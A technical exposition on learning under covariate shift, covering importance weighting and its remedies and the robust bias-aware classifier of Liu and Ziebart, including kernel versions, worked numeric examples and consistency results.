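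Suppose the true probability of a positive label in that last region is 0.7. All four labels are positive with probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. In that case, the classifier can reduce its training log loss by moving its prediction there towards 1, and the lower-weight examples elsewhere do little to prevent this. If it predicts 0.99, its average log loss in the region is about 2.0 bits, compared with 0.88 for predicting 0.7 and 1 for predicting 0.5. A linear classifier will also extend its steep slope to inputs further out, where it has no examples.

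A new source sample would contain four different heavily weighted examples, perhaps with mixed labels, and could produce a very different classifier, which is the high variance that Liu and Ziebart describe. A penalty on large coefficients limits both problems, but they argue that weighted training has no principled way to set it, because the right strength depends on how well the source sample represents the target. They make this argument while proposing a rival method, but weighted cross-validation, the obvious way to choose the penalty, does rely on the same few heavily weighted examples.

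### Clipping and flattening the weights

The simplest remedy is to replace w(x) with min(w(x), θ) for some cap θ. No example can then count for more than θ, but the loss on inputs whose original weights exceed θ is undercounted, and collecting more data doesn't correct this. With μ = 2 and a cap of 10, the effective sample size of 1,000 examples rises from 18 to about 154, but the average weight falls from 1 to 0.72. The missing 28% all comes from inputs above 2.15, which hold 44% of the target distribution.

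Cortes and colleagues expect capping the weights to help less when large weights are accurate than when they result from estimation errors. In their two-dimensional experiment, capping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it increased the error.

For any substitute weight function u(x), Cortes and colleagues prove a bound consisting of the bias |E_p[(w − u)ℓ]| and a variance term that depends on the mean square of u. This bound led them to a different remedy, in which they sorted the examples by weight, divided them into equal-sized groups, and gave each example the average weight of its group. The method ranges from unweighted training, with a single group, to full weighting, with one group per example. When they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, training converged faster than with the original weights.

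Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights is also common. This keeps every weight below 1 and adds a small bias, but it does not remove the underlying problem. If the target is N(5, 1), nearly all of 1,000 source examples have tiny weights. Without normalisation, the estimated probabilities of an event and its opposite typically add up to a few hundredths. With normalisation they add up to 1, but they depend almost entirely on one or two examples.

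For the shifted Gaussians, flattening the weights to w^λ, with λ between 0 and 1, makes them proportional to exp(λμx), the same form as the weights for a target centred on λμ. Flattening with λ = 0.5 and μ = 2 is therefore the same as fully weighting for N(1, 1), halfway between source and target. The effective sample size rises from 18 to 368, which makes the fit more stable, but the fit is for the wrong population. If λ is at most 0.5, the mean square of the flattened weights is at most 1 by Jensen's inequality, so their variance is finite even for targets like N(0, 100).

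Zhang and colleagues analyze a linear model fitted by least squares, with known weights w raised to the power λ. For each λ, the fitted coefficients are approximately normal around a limit, and their variance contains w^(2λ). If the linear model is well specified, the limit is the same for every λ, so weighting only adds variance. They prove that in this case the expected target error of the unweighted fit is no higher than that of any average of the candidate fits.

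When averaging fits over λ, the method chooses each fit's share by comparing the possible averages with the fully weighted fit on the target inputs and adding a penalty for variance. Multiplying this penalty by a fixed 2 is enough for the guarantee under misspecification, but the guarantee for well-specified models requires a multiplier that grows with the sample size. A multiplier that grows slowly can satisfy both guarantees.

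The assumptions are fairly demanding. Requiring bounded weights excludes all the shifted Gaussians above. The guarantee under misspecification also requires the error in the estimated weights to become negligible compared with the error from misspecification. In addition, the method's reference point is the fully weighted fit, which is usually the noisiest candidate when the weights vary a lot.

### Weighting the residuals instead of the outcomes

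Control variates reduce variance without changing the weights. The idea is to subtract from a noisy estimate something that has an average of zero but a similar error. Lam, Li and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, apply it to the average outcome in the target. They fit a regression ĝ(x) to the labelled source data, and then compute

(1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ)[yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ)] + (1/m) Σⱼ ĝ(x′ⱼ),

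where ŵ is the estimated weight and the x′ⱼ are the m target inputs. The second sum predicts the average outcome from the regression alone, and the first uses the weighted residuals to correct the regression's errors. Large weights now multiply residuals, which are usually smaller than the outcomes. If the residuals are a third as large, the variance of the weighted part falls to a ninth, as if the 18 effective examples at μ = 2 had become about 165.

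This estimator has the same form as the **doubly robust** estimators used in causal inference, whose name comes from their bias. Write g(x) for the true average outcome at x, and treat ŵ and ĝ as fixed functions, fitted on separate data. The expected value of the estimate minus the true answer is

E_p[ŵ(g − ĝ)] + E_q[ĝ] − E_q[g] = E_p[ŵ(g − ĝ)] − E_p[w(g − ĝ)] = **E_p[(ŵ − w)(g − ĝ)]**.

The bias is zero if either the weights or the regression is correct. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is the average product of two small errors. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, warn that the estimate can still be misleading when both are wrong. They add that flexible machine-learning models reduce this risk but need more computation and tuning.

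Lam and colleagues estimate the weights by kernel mean matching and assume that the true weights have an upper limit. Their guarantee depends on θ, which here measures how smooth g is. With n examples of each kind, the error shrinks like n^(−θ/(2θ+2)), compared with n^(−θ/(2θ+4)) in the best known result for kernel mean matching alone. At θ = 1 these rates are n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/6). The analyst has to know θ to get the better rate, but a default setting is guaranteed to do no worse than kernel mean matching alone. If g belongs to the kernel's function space, both methods achieve n^(−1/2).

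The measured gains are small. In a simulation with ten input variables, 50 labelled examples and 500 target inputs, the method's mean squared error was 0.913, compared with 0.949 for kernel mean matching and 0.997 for regression alone. In the other five settings, its error was within about 0.5% of that of kernel mean matching, and sometimes higher.

The same correction works for training if losses replace outcomes. On a breast cancer dataset with artificially biased training data, it gave the lowest test error in five of six comparisons. But the correction works best when ĝ is accurate on the target, and an analyst with such a regression could often use it as the predictor instead. The method makes more sense for estimating an average, for checking an existing model, or when the final model has to be simple.

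Lang and colleagues give each target input the label of the nearest source input, which avoids modelling either the weights or the outcomes. A source example's weight is then proportional to the number of target inputs it is nearest to. They prove that the error of the resulting average shrinks like 1/√n. For the basic version, one condition of this result is that the expected squared distance to the nearest source input falls faster than 1/n. Typical smooth distributions meet this condition with one input variable but not with two or more. The weights can also still be large, because an isolated source example may be the nearest to many target inputs.

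### Estimating weights that have no upper limit

The relative ratio is the target density divided by the density of a mixture of source and target. Using it directly as the weight is a smooth form of clipping. With an equal mixture, ordinary weights of 4 and 100 become 1.6 and 1.98. This keeps the variance small but introduces bias, because inputs 100 times as common in the target as in the source get only about 24% more weight than inputs 4 times as common. Liu and colleagues avoid this bias by converting the relative ratio back to ordinary weights, with a cap that rises as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.

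In one example, inputs lie between 0 and 1, the source is uniform and the target has density −log x. The weight is therefore −log x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. Its mean square under the source is only 2, so 1,000 source examples give an effective sample size of about 500. Methods that assume an upper limit on the weight have no guarantee here, even though the shift is mild.

Liu and colleagues assume that E_p[w^k] is finite for some k above 2, and that the relative ratio is smooth enough to belong to the kernel's function space. If ι ≥ 1/2 measures this smoothness and N is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the error of the estimated weights is at most of order

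N^(−[ι/(2ι+1)](1 − 4/k)).

The bound shrinks only if k is greater than 4, so the method in effect requires more than the stated assumption. If every power of w has a finite mean, as in the −log x example, the exponent can get arbitrarily close to ι/(2ι+1).

They then use the estimated weights in a kernel regression. If every power of w has a finite mean, and N grows at least as fast as n^(1+1/(2ι)), the regression's target error shrinks at nearly the best rate any method could achieve. At ι = 1/2, this means N must grow like n². For 1,000 labelled examples, that suggests roughly a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, although the theorem fixes only the growth rate. Liu and colleagues argue that unlabelled data are often cheap enough. That is plausible for text from the web, but less so for patients at a single hospital.

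The theorem also assumes that the true regression function belongs to the kernel's function space, and Liu and colleagues leave the misspecified case open. This gap matters because misspecification is the main reason to reweight.

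## Robust bias-aware classification

Clipping, flattening and control variates all keep the weighted average loss and try to reduce its noise. Liu and Ziebart's robust bias-aware (RBA) classifier instead uses the labelled data only to estimate unweighted averages over the source distribution, so a few examples with large weights cannot dominate. These averages leave much about the target labels undetermined, and the analyst plans for the worst case among the remaining possibilities.

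### The game

The analyst picks label probabilities P̂(y|x) for every input x. An adversary then picks the probabilities P̌(y|x) that the target labels will follow, and the analyst pays the expected log loss on the target:

min over P̂, max over P̌ in Ξ, of E_q[Σ_y P̌(y|x) · (−log P̂(y|x))].

Both players take the target inputs q(x) as given. The adversary controls only the labels, and the set Ξ limits its choices. To define Ξ, the analyst chooses a vector of features f(x, y), such as the label multiplied by each input variable, and takes its source average, c = E_p[f(x, y)]. The adversary's probabilities must produce the same average on the source inputs:

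E_p[Σ_y P̌(y|x) f(x, y)] = c.

Under covariate shift, label probabilities that contradict the source data cannot be right for the target either.

Group A again makes up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, and group B makes up the rest, but the labels are now positive or negative. The only feature is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, so c is the share of positives in the source, say 89.8%. If a and b are the shares of positives in groups A and B, the adversary may choose any pair with 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.898. It could make both shares 89.8%, or make everyone in group A positive and only 49% of group B.

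### Why the answer has maximum entropy

The expected loss is linear in P̌ and convex in P̂, and Ξ is a convex set, so the value of the game stays the same if the adversary moves first. An analyst who knows P̌ minimises the expected log loss by predicting P̌ itself. The loss is then the entropy of P̌, which is the average of −log P̌(y|x) when the labels follow P̌. The adversary therefore chooses the label probabilities with the highest entropy that Ξ allows, and these are also the analyst's best prediction:

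maximise E_q[−Σ_y P(y|x) log P(y|x)] subject to E_p[Σ_y P(y|x) f(x, y)] = c.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, show that maximum entropy and minimax log loss coincide under very general conditions, and trace the result back to Flemming Topsøe in 1979. Liu and Ziebart add a second input distribution, so that the entropy is taken over the target and the constraints over the source. The solution is therefore uncertain where the target is dense, and it satisfies the constraints mainly through confident predictions where the target is sparse.

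### The form of the solution

Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, write out the derivation for a more general version of the game. For the original game, attach a vector of multipliers θ to the feature constraints and a multiplier λ(x) to the requirement that the probabilities at each x add up to one. With natural logarithms, the Lagrangian is

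−Σ_x q(x) Σ_y P(y|x) log P(y|x) + θ·[Σ_x p(x) Σ_y P(y|x) f(x, y) − c] + Σ_x λ(x)[Σ_y P(y|x) − 1].

Setting its derivative with respect to a single probability P(y|x) to zero gives

−q(x) log P(y|x) − q(x) + p(x) θ·f(x, y) + λ(x) = 0,

and dividing by q(x) gives

log P(y|x) = r(x) θ·f(x, y) + [λ(x)/q(x) − 1].

The bracket is the same for every label, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one. Hence

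**P(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x) θ·f(x, y))**.

Without r(x), this would be ordinary logistic regression. The ratio appears because changing the prediction at x changes the entropy in proportion to q(x) and the constraints in proportion to p(x).

With two classes, only the difference between their scores θ·f(x, y) matters. If that difference is 1, the more likely class gets a probability of 0.98 at r = 4, 0.73 at r = 1, 0.56 at r = 0.25 and 0.5 at r = 0. In the example, r is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for group A and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for group B. Setting θ = 1 gives predictions of 0.982 for group A and 0.562 for group B, so the source share is 0.8 × 0.982 + 0.2 × 0.562 = 0.898. This matches c, so θ = 1 is the solution. The classifier is nearly certain about group A and close to an even guess about group B, which makes up most of the target.

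An input that never occurs in the source has r(x) = 0, and every label gets probability 1/k, so the method doesn't need the support condition that reweighting depends on. Liu and Ziebart justify this caution by noting that the labels of inputs at the edges of the source distribution could be different with almost no effect on the source statistics. Where the target is very sparse, r(x) is huge and the predictions are almost certain, but few target inputs fall there.

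With continuous inputs, the predictions approach 0.5 gradually. Let the source be N(0, 1) and the target N(2, 1), so r(x) = exp(2 − 2x), and suppose the score difference is x. Logistic regression with that score would put the probability of a positive label at 0.73 for x = 1, 0.88 for x = 2 and 0.95 for x = 3. The RBA formula gives 0.73, 0.57 and 0.51. Half the target distribution lies above x = 2, where the RBA probabilities are between 0.5 and 0.57.

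### Training on source examples alone

The remaining task is to find θ. By duality, the right θ is the one that minimises the target log loss of the resulting predictor. This seems to require target labels. But write Z(x) for the sum of exp(r(x) θ·f(x, y)) over the labels, so that the loss on one example is log Z(x) − r(x) θ·f(x, y). Since q(x)r(x) = p(x), averaging the second term over the target is the same as averaging θ·f(x, y) over the source. The expected target log loss is therefore

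E_q[log Z(x)] − θ·c.

(This step requires that q(x) > 0 wherever p(x) > 0, the reverse of the support condition for reweighting.)

Differentiating log Z(x) with respect to θ brings out another factor of r(x), which again turns the target average into a source average. The gradient of the loss is

E_p[Σ_y P_θ(y|x) f(x, y)] − c,

the difference between the average features that the model predicts on the source and those that the analyst observes there. Both parts are plain averages over the source. The target distribution still affects the answer, because P_θ contains r(x), but no importance weight multiplies any example. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, stress this difference from weighted training, which approximates the target loss itself with a weighted sample.

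Liu and Ziebart's training algorithm follows directly:

1. Compute c̃, the average of f(xᵢ, yᵢ) over the n source examples, and start from θ = 0, which gives uniform predictions.
2. For every source input xᵢ and every possible label y, compute r(xᵢ) θ·f(xᵢ, y), then exponentiate and normalise to get P_θ(y|xᵢ).
3. Compute the gap c̃ − (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y P_θ(y|xᵢ) f(xᵢ, y).
4. Subtract the gradient of the regularisation penalty from the gap, and move θ a small step in the resulting direction.
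5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, with smaller and smaller steps, until that direction is close to zero.

The problem is convex, so this converges to the global optimum. The printed algorithm adds the penalty's gradient in step 4, but the objective requires subtracting it, as *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015) does. To predict the label of a new target input, the analyst computes r(x) for that input and applies the formula.

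In the two-group example without a penalty, the classifier predicts 50% positives on the source at θ = 0, so the gap is 0.398. A step of size 1 takes θ to 0.398. The classifier then predicts 83% positives for group A and 52% for group B, or 77% overall, which reduces the gap to 0.128. Further steps bring θ to 1.

With the normal distributions above, weighted training had an effective sample size of about 18 from 1,000 source examples, whereas RBA training uses averages that weight all 1,000 equally. These averages are precise, but they mostly describe inputs that are rare in the target, so they are not very informative about the target.

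### Features limit the adversary

Each feature in RBA classification adds a constraint on the adversary, whereas in logistic regression the features determine how the model extrapolates. With too few features, the adversary can satisfy the constraints by assigning confident labels where target data are sparse and nearly uniform label probabilities across the rest of the target. Liu and Ziebart therefore advise choosing features that prevent the adversary from confining all the certainty to regions with little target data.

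The two-group classifier gives uncertain predictions for group B because its single statistic does not separate the groups. If the analyst instead uses one feature for positives in group A and another for positives in group B, the source data fix both a and b. The adversary then has no choice left, and the classifier predicts the true share in each group. The ratios of 4 and 0.25 are still in the formula, but the two components of θ adjust to cancel them. More generally, r(x) makes predictions cautious only to the extent that the features leave the adversary free to choose.

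Liu, Fathony and Ziebart give a two-dimensional example in which the source and target distributions partly overlap. With first-order features, the classifier had a target entropy of 0.93 bits and a log loss of 0.74. Adding second- and third-order features reduced these to 0.73 and 0.53, even though the true boundary between the classes was a straight line. In logistic regression, the extra features could only lead to overfitting, but here they helped by ruling out some of the adversary's options where the two distributions overlap. Kernels can supply very many such features with little computation.

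### Regularisation as slack

With a finite sample, the analyst has only the estimate c̃, and forcing the adversary to match it exactly could exclude the true label probabilities. Liu and Ziebart therefore let the adversary's average differ from c̃ by up to ε in some norm. In the dual problem, this slack becomes a penalty ε‖θ‖ on the parameters. The penalty weight ε is the sampling error the analyst wants to allow for, and the analyst can use standard bounds on sampling error as a guide to its size.

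In their experiments, Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart gave each feature its own penalty of two standard deviations divided by √n, roughly half the width of a 95% confidence interval for its mean. With 100 examples and 89.8% positives, the penalty is 2 × 0.303/10 ≈ 0.061, so the adversary can choose any source share of positives from 83.8% to 95.9%. It chooses 83.8%, which allows the most uncertainty. The solution moves from θ = 1 to about 0.59, and the predictions move from 0.98 and 0.56 to 0.91 and 0.54.

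The slack allows only for errors in the source averages, so it depends on the number of source examples and the spread of the features, but not on how far the target has moved. The ratio in the formula accounts for the shift.

### What the classifier guarantees

Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart state the main guarantee. If the true label probabilities p(y|x) lie in Ξ, then

**E_q[−Σ_y p(y|x) log P̂(y|x)] ≤ E_q[−Σ_y P̂(y|x) log P̂(y|x)]**.

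The left side is the target log loss, and the right side is the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the target. The inequality holds because this entropy is the value of the game, which is the classifier's largest expected log loss over all members of Ξ, and the true label probabilities are a member of Ξ.

The analyst can compute the right side using only unlabelled target inputs and the ratio. It can't exceed log₂ k, because no distribution over k labels has more entropy than the uniform one. An RBA classifier that meets the theorem's conditions is therefore never worse on average than uniform guessing, whereas weighted training has no such limit.

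When the adversary must match c exactly, the two sides are equal. The expected target loss is E_q[log Z(x)] − θ·c, which depends on the true labels only through c, so it is the same for every member of Ξ. Grünwald and Dawid call a prediction with this property an equalizer rule. For example, the two-group classifier with θ = 1 has a target entropy of 0.82 bits, and its log loss is also 0.82 bits, both when each group has 89.8% positives and when group A has 100% and group B has 49%.

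The guarantee holds on average over the whole target, not for each group. If group A is entirely positive and group B is 49% positive, the log loss in group B is 1.01 bits, slightly more than the predictions' entropy of 0.99 there. Group A's loss of 0.03 bits, against an entropy of 0.13, offsets this excess in the average. A hospital therefore can't rely on the bound for one particular type of patient.

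Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart also give a finite-sample version of the bound. If the analyst chooses the slack so that the sample averages differ from their expected values by more than the slack with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α the true label probabilities lie in the relaxed set and the bound holds. In the example with 100 observations, the slack raises the bound from 0.82 to 0.88 bits. If the true share is 89.8%, the actual loss is 0.83 bits, slightly below the new bound.

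They needed this result for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses examples for people to label. A common strategy is to request labels where the model is most uncertain. With an RBA classifier, reducing the model's uncertainty also lowers an upper bound on its loss, which gives the strategy a justification that it lacks with logistic regression.

A different question is how much worse θ is when the analyst estimates the gradient from a sample. For d features and n source examples, Liu and Ziebart's 2017 paper bounds the resulting increase in the worst-case loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

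d log(2d/δ)/(4Mn).

M measures the curvature of the objective, which comes from a squared penalty on θ. With 10 features, 1,000 examples, M = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.15 nats, or 0.22 bits. The main difference from the bounds for reweighting is that this one doesn't include the mean squared weight. But weakening the penalty as n grows also reduces M, so the bound then shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

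All these guarantees assume that r(x) is known. Liu and Ziebart treat estimating it as an "orthogonal problem" and expect methods developed for importance weights to work. Converting target averages to source averages relies on q(x)r(x) = p(x), which an estimated ratio satisfies only approximately. Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart warn that predictions become needlessly uncertain if the source density estimate is too narrow, and that the guarantee is unlikely to hold if the estimate is too broad. If the target density is wrong, the guarantee applies to a different population from the real one. Liu (2016) still listed the requirements on the ratio as a question for future work in *Robust Classification under Covariate Shift with Application to Active Learning*.

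### Weighted training as a special case

Liu and Ziebart's last theorem concerns what happens when the analyst assumes more about the target. Suppose the analyst estimates a target average by reweighting the source examples, and requires the adversary to match it on the target:

E_q[Σ_y P̌(y|x) f(x, y)] = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ, yᵢ).

The constraints now involve q(x) instead of p(x), so the ratio in the derivation becomes q(x)/q(x) = 1 and the solution is P(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·f(x, y)). This is ordinary logistic regression, and the best θ is the one that minimises the weighted log loss. (For a finite sample, the match is exact if the analyst also computes the average of log Z(x) from the weighted source examples.)

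Weighted logistic regression is thus a minimax method too. It protects against the worst label probabilities among those that match reweighted averages on the target. Choosing between the two methods therefore means deciding which statistics to treat as known. The reweighted averages are right in expectation but can be far off in a finite sample, and training without enough slack fits them as if they were accurate.

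The two-group example shows what each choice gives with unlimited data. The entries are target log losses in bits.

| Method | A and B both 89.8% positive | A 100%, B 49% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted training, one feature | 0.48 | 1.44 |
| Weighted training, one feature | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| RBA, one feature | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| RBA, one feature per group | 0.48 | 0.80 |

With one feature, RBA does better than weighted training if the groups differ sharply and much worse if they are alike. An analyst who has good reason to think the groups are alike gives up 0.34 bits by using RBA to guard against a difference they don't expect. Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor reject minimax methods, but they caution that all of them have problems. With a feature for each group, all three methods reach the figures in the last row.

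The theorem does not show that weighted training is wrong or that its assumption is usually false. In the two-group problem with 100 source examples, when both groups have 89.8% positives, the standard error of the share of positives is about 0.03 unweighted and 0.05 weighted. That is a modest increase in exchange for an average that describes the right population. When 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of only 18, the standard error of a share near one half is about 0.12, and treating the weighted average as known is much harder to defend.

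The 2017 paper by Liu and Ziebart also describes classifiers between RBA and weighted training. The analyst picks a distribution g(x) to which the source statistics should generalise, reweights the source examples by g(x)/p(x), and obtains P(y|x) ∝ exp([g(x)/q(x)] θ·f(x, y)). Choosing g = p gives the RBA classifier, and g = q gives weighted training. In a synthetic example with 100 points and 5% label noise, widening g from the source towards the target first reduced the target log loss, but going all the way to g = q increased it.

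With many inputs, the original classifier can become too cautious to be useful, so an intermediate choice may be necessary. Suppose 20 independent inputs each shift by half a standard deviation. The ratio r is about 12 at the centre of the source and 0.08 at the centre of the target. If the scores are the same at both points, a classifier that gives a label 95% probability at the source centre gives it only 50.5% at the target centre. Liu and Ziebart address this by letting g differ between features, so that a feature of one input variable uses the ratio for that variable alone. With such ratios for all 20 variables, the 95% would fall only to about 91%. But the analyst then has to reweight each feature's source average to account for the shift in the other 19 variables. The mean squared weight is exp(19 × 0.25) ≈ 116, compared with 148 for full reweighting, so most of the variance of full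 reweighting returns.

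## Kernels and the representer theorem in robust bias-aware prediction

With only a few features, an RBA classifier's predictions stay close to uniform where the target density is high, as they did for group B in the two-group problem. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart note that this gets worse as the target distribution moves further from the source.

More features would help, but their number grows quickly. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, which give 308,505 products of up to two pixels and about 81 million of up to three. A classifier needs a set of these for each label. The kernel (1 + x·x′)² gives the inner product of two vectors of (rescaled) second-order features with little more computation than multiplying 784 pairs of numbers. This helps only if the fitted classifier depends on the features solely through kernel values, which the representer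 theorem guarantees for most kernel methods.

### The ordinary representer theorem

Suppose an analyst picks the function f in a kernel's function space that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖f‖².

The space may have infinitely many dimensions, but by the representer theorem every minimiser has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

with one coefficient per training example. De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2004), in *Some Properties of Regularized Kernel Methods*, credit the first version, for squared loss, to Kimeldorf and Wahba.

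The proof splits f into g + h, where g is a weighted sum of the functions K(xᵢ, ·) and h is orthogonal to all of them. In a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, f(xᵢ) is the inner product of f with K(xᵢ, ·), so h adds nothing to the value of f at any training input. Removing h therefore leaves every training loss unchanged and lowers the penalty by λ‖h‖², so h is zero at the minimum.

With log loss and several classes, f(x, y) gives each label a score, and the probability of the observed label depends on every label's score. The kernel must therefore compare pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′). A common choice equals K(x, x′) if the two labels agree and 0 if they don't. As *Kernel methods in machine learning* explains, the solution needs a coefficient for every combination of a training input and a possible label, including labels that never occurred with that input. A hundred examples and ten classes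 give 1,000 coefficients.

### From an expected target loss to source examples

The proof relies on the loss being a sum over labelled examples that the analyst has. In RBA classification, θ minimises the expected target log loss plus a penalty,

E_q[−log P(y|x)] + λ‖θ‖²,

and there are no labelled target examples on which to centre the kernel functions. The analyst does have labelled source examples, but they come from a different distribution from the one in the objective. Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to this case in three steps. Write φ(x, y) for the feature vector and K for the kernel that gives its inner products.

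**Absorb the ratio into the features.** Define φ′(x, y) = r(x)φ(x, y). The RBA formula becomes P(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·φ′(x, y)), which has the form of ordinary logistic regression. The kernel for the new features is

K′((x, y), (x′, y′)) = r(x) r(x′) K((x, y), (x′, y′)).

**Apply a representer theorem for expected losses.** De Vito and colleagues replace the average over training examples with an expectation over any distribution ρ. The minimiser is then

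f(x) = −(1/2λ) E_ρ[α(x′, y′) K(x, x′)],

where α(x′, y′) is the slope of the loss at the minimiser's own prediction for x′. If ρ puts probability 1/n on each training example, this is the usual finite sum. Taking the target as ρ and K′ as the kernel, and including the constant in α, gives

f(x, y) = E_q[α(x′, y′) r(x) r(x′) K((x, y), (x′, y′))].

The theorem requires a convex loss and a kernel that is not too large on average. For losses of bounded slope, such as logistic loss, a finite mean of √K′((x, y), (x, y)) under the target suffices. That mean equals E_q[r(x)√K] = E_p[√K], so any bounded kernel qualifies, even when r(x) is unbounded. De Vito and colleagues prove their result for functions with a single real output, so applying it to several label scores requires a small extension.

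**Change the expectation from target to source.** The factor r(x) does not depend on x′, so it comes out of the expectation. The factor r(x′) turns q(x′) into p(x′), and under covariate shift the labels follow the same p(y′|x′) in both distributions. Hence

**f(x, y) = r(x) E_p[α(x′, y′) K((x, y), (x′, y′))]**.

This expectation uses only labelled source data. The target distribution enters through r(x), which scales the whole score at the input whose label is being predicted.

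### The finite-sample version and its gradient

With n source examples, the classifier is

P(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x) s(x, y)), where s(x, y) = Σᵢ Σ_y′ β_iy′ K((x, y), (xᵢ, y′)).

One can check this form without the theorem. At the minimum, the gradient from RBA training plus the gradient of the penalty is zero:

(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y P(y|xᵢ) φ(xᵢ, y) − c̃ + 2λθ = 0.

Since c̃ is the average of φ(xᵢ, yᵢ), solving for θ gives a weighted sum of the vectors φ(xᵢ, y), with coefficients

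β_iy = [1(y = yᵢ) − P(y|xᵢ)] / (2λn).

Here 1(y = yᵢ) is 1 for the observed label and 0 for the others. The observed label gets a positive coefficient, the other labels get negative ones, and the coefficients for each input add up to zero. An example whose observed label the model already predicts with near certainty has almost no influence. Replacing the source expectation with an average over the labelled examples gives a version with coefficients for the observed labels alone, which would generally exclude this solution.

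The probabilities P(y|xᵢ) themselves depend on the coefficients, so the analyst has to find them by iteration. The derivative of the objective with respect to the coefficient of the pair (xⱼ, y′) is

(1/n) Σᵢ [Σ_y P(y|xᵢ) K((xⱼ, y′), (xᵢ, y)) − K((xⱼ, y′), (xᵢ, yᵢ))] + 2λ s(xⱼ, y′).

The bracket compares two similarities: how close the pair is to the source inputs with the labels the model predicts, and how close it is to the same inputs with their observed labels. If the pair is closer to the observed data, gradient descent raises its coefficient. (Liu and colleagues print λ where the penalty λ‖θ‖² gives 2λ, which only changes the scale of the penalty.)

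This is also the gradient of an importance-weighted log loss. For this model, the weighted loss of one example is

w(xᵢ)[log Z(xᵢ) − r(xᵢ) s(xᵢ, yᵢ)],

where Z(x) again normalises the probabilities. Differentiating with respect to a score brings out a factor of r(xᵢ), which cancels w(xᵢ). Changing one label's score by 0.1 therefore changes an example's weighted loss by at most 0.1, however large the weight. In weighted logistic regression, the same change could alter the loss by up to 0.1 times the weight.

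### Kernels as constraints on the adversary

In RBA classification, kernels mainly add constraints on the adversary, one for every feature in the kernel's space, whereas most methods use kernels to get curved decision boundaries. Kernel mean matching also compares averages in a kernel's feature space, but it uses them to find weights for the source inputs, while kernel RBA uses them to restrict the labels an adversary can assign to those inputs.

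Liu and colleagues also tried kernels on the two-dimensional problem with a straight boundary, where higher-order features had already helped. Kernels improved the predictions on the target too:

| Features or kernel | Target log loss | Entropy of predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear features | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Polynomial kernel, order 2 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
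| Polynomial kernel, order 3 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The Gaussian kernel helped least, perhaps because Liu and colleagues gave it a large width to keep the plotted boundary nearly straight.

They also argue that richer kernels make the entropy a tighter bound on the loss. The table supports this only for the third-order kernel, and the size of the difference between the entropy and the loss also depends on the penalty. With a penalty of λ‖θ‖², the adversary may violate its constraints. It maximises the expected entropy on the target minus ‖gap‖²/(4λ), where the gap is the difference between the average features its labels produce on the source and the observed ones, so a smaller λ penalises mismatches more heavily. Apart from sampling error, the entropy then exceeds the log loss by 2λ‖θ‖².

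If the kernel is universal, so that its functions can approximate any continuous function, and the adversary must match the source's feature averages exactly, then it must choose the true p(y|x) at every input that occurs in the source. No other choice gives the right average for every feature. The penalty keeps the predictions cautious, and it has more effect where r(x) is small.

Consider a version of the two-group problem where both groups have 89.8% positives and the kernel is 1 for two positive pairs from the same group and 0 otherwise, which is equivalent to one feature per group. The classifier predicts 89.8% when r(x) times the score equals the log odds, 2.17. This requires a score of 0.54 in group A, where r = 4, and 8.7 in group B, where r = 0.25. The penalty is larger for larger scores, so with unlimited data and λ = 0.01, the classifier predicts 88.5% for group A but only 65%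 for group B. Reducing λ to 0.0001 raises the predictions to 89.8% and 89.0%.

Large importance weights therefore still cause a problem in kernel RBA, although they no longer let a few examples dominate the fit. To predict the true log odds, the score has to equal w(x) times those log odds, and the penalty pulls the prediction towards uniform wherever this product is large. For a source of N(0, 1), a target of N(2, 1) and true log odds of x, the score at x = 3 would have to be about 164.

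### Consistency in log loss

A method is consistent if its expected loss approaches the lowest possible value as the amount of data grows. Steinwart (2001), in *On the Influence of the Kernel on the Consistency of Support Vector Machines*, showed that a universal kernel gives one well-known family of classifiers this property on a large class of problems, provided that the analyst chooses the penalty well. Liu and colleagues state a similar result for kernel RBA. If the kernel is bounded and universal, λ tends to zero more slowly than 1/m, and the ratio r(x) is accurate, then

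E_q[loss of the fitted classifier] − E_q[loss of the best classifier] → 0

with probability 1, where the loss is log loss.

The Gaussian kernel is bounded, and it is universal on any closed and bounded set of inputs. A polynomial kernel of fixed order is not universal because it has only finitely many features, so the theorem does not cover the second-order polynomial kernel that Liu and colleagues used in their benchmark comparisons.

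The condition on λ guards against two errors. If λ stayed at 0.01 in the two-group problem, the prediction for group B would remain at 65% however many examples the analyst collected. If λ shrank too fast, the classifier would fit the noise in the sample. The paper's first theorem uses m for the number of target inputs, but training uses only the n labelled source examples, so n must be the number that matters. "More slowly than 1/n" also looks like a simplification. The proof relies on *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers* (Steinwart, 2005), where the condition for logistic loss depends on the kernel. The penalty must shrink more slowly for a general universal kernel than for a smooth one like the Gaussian.

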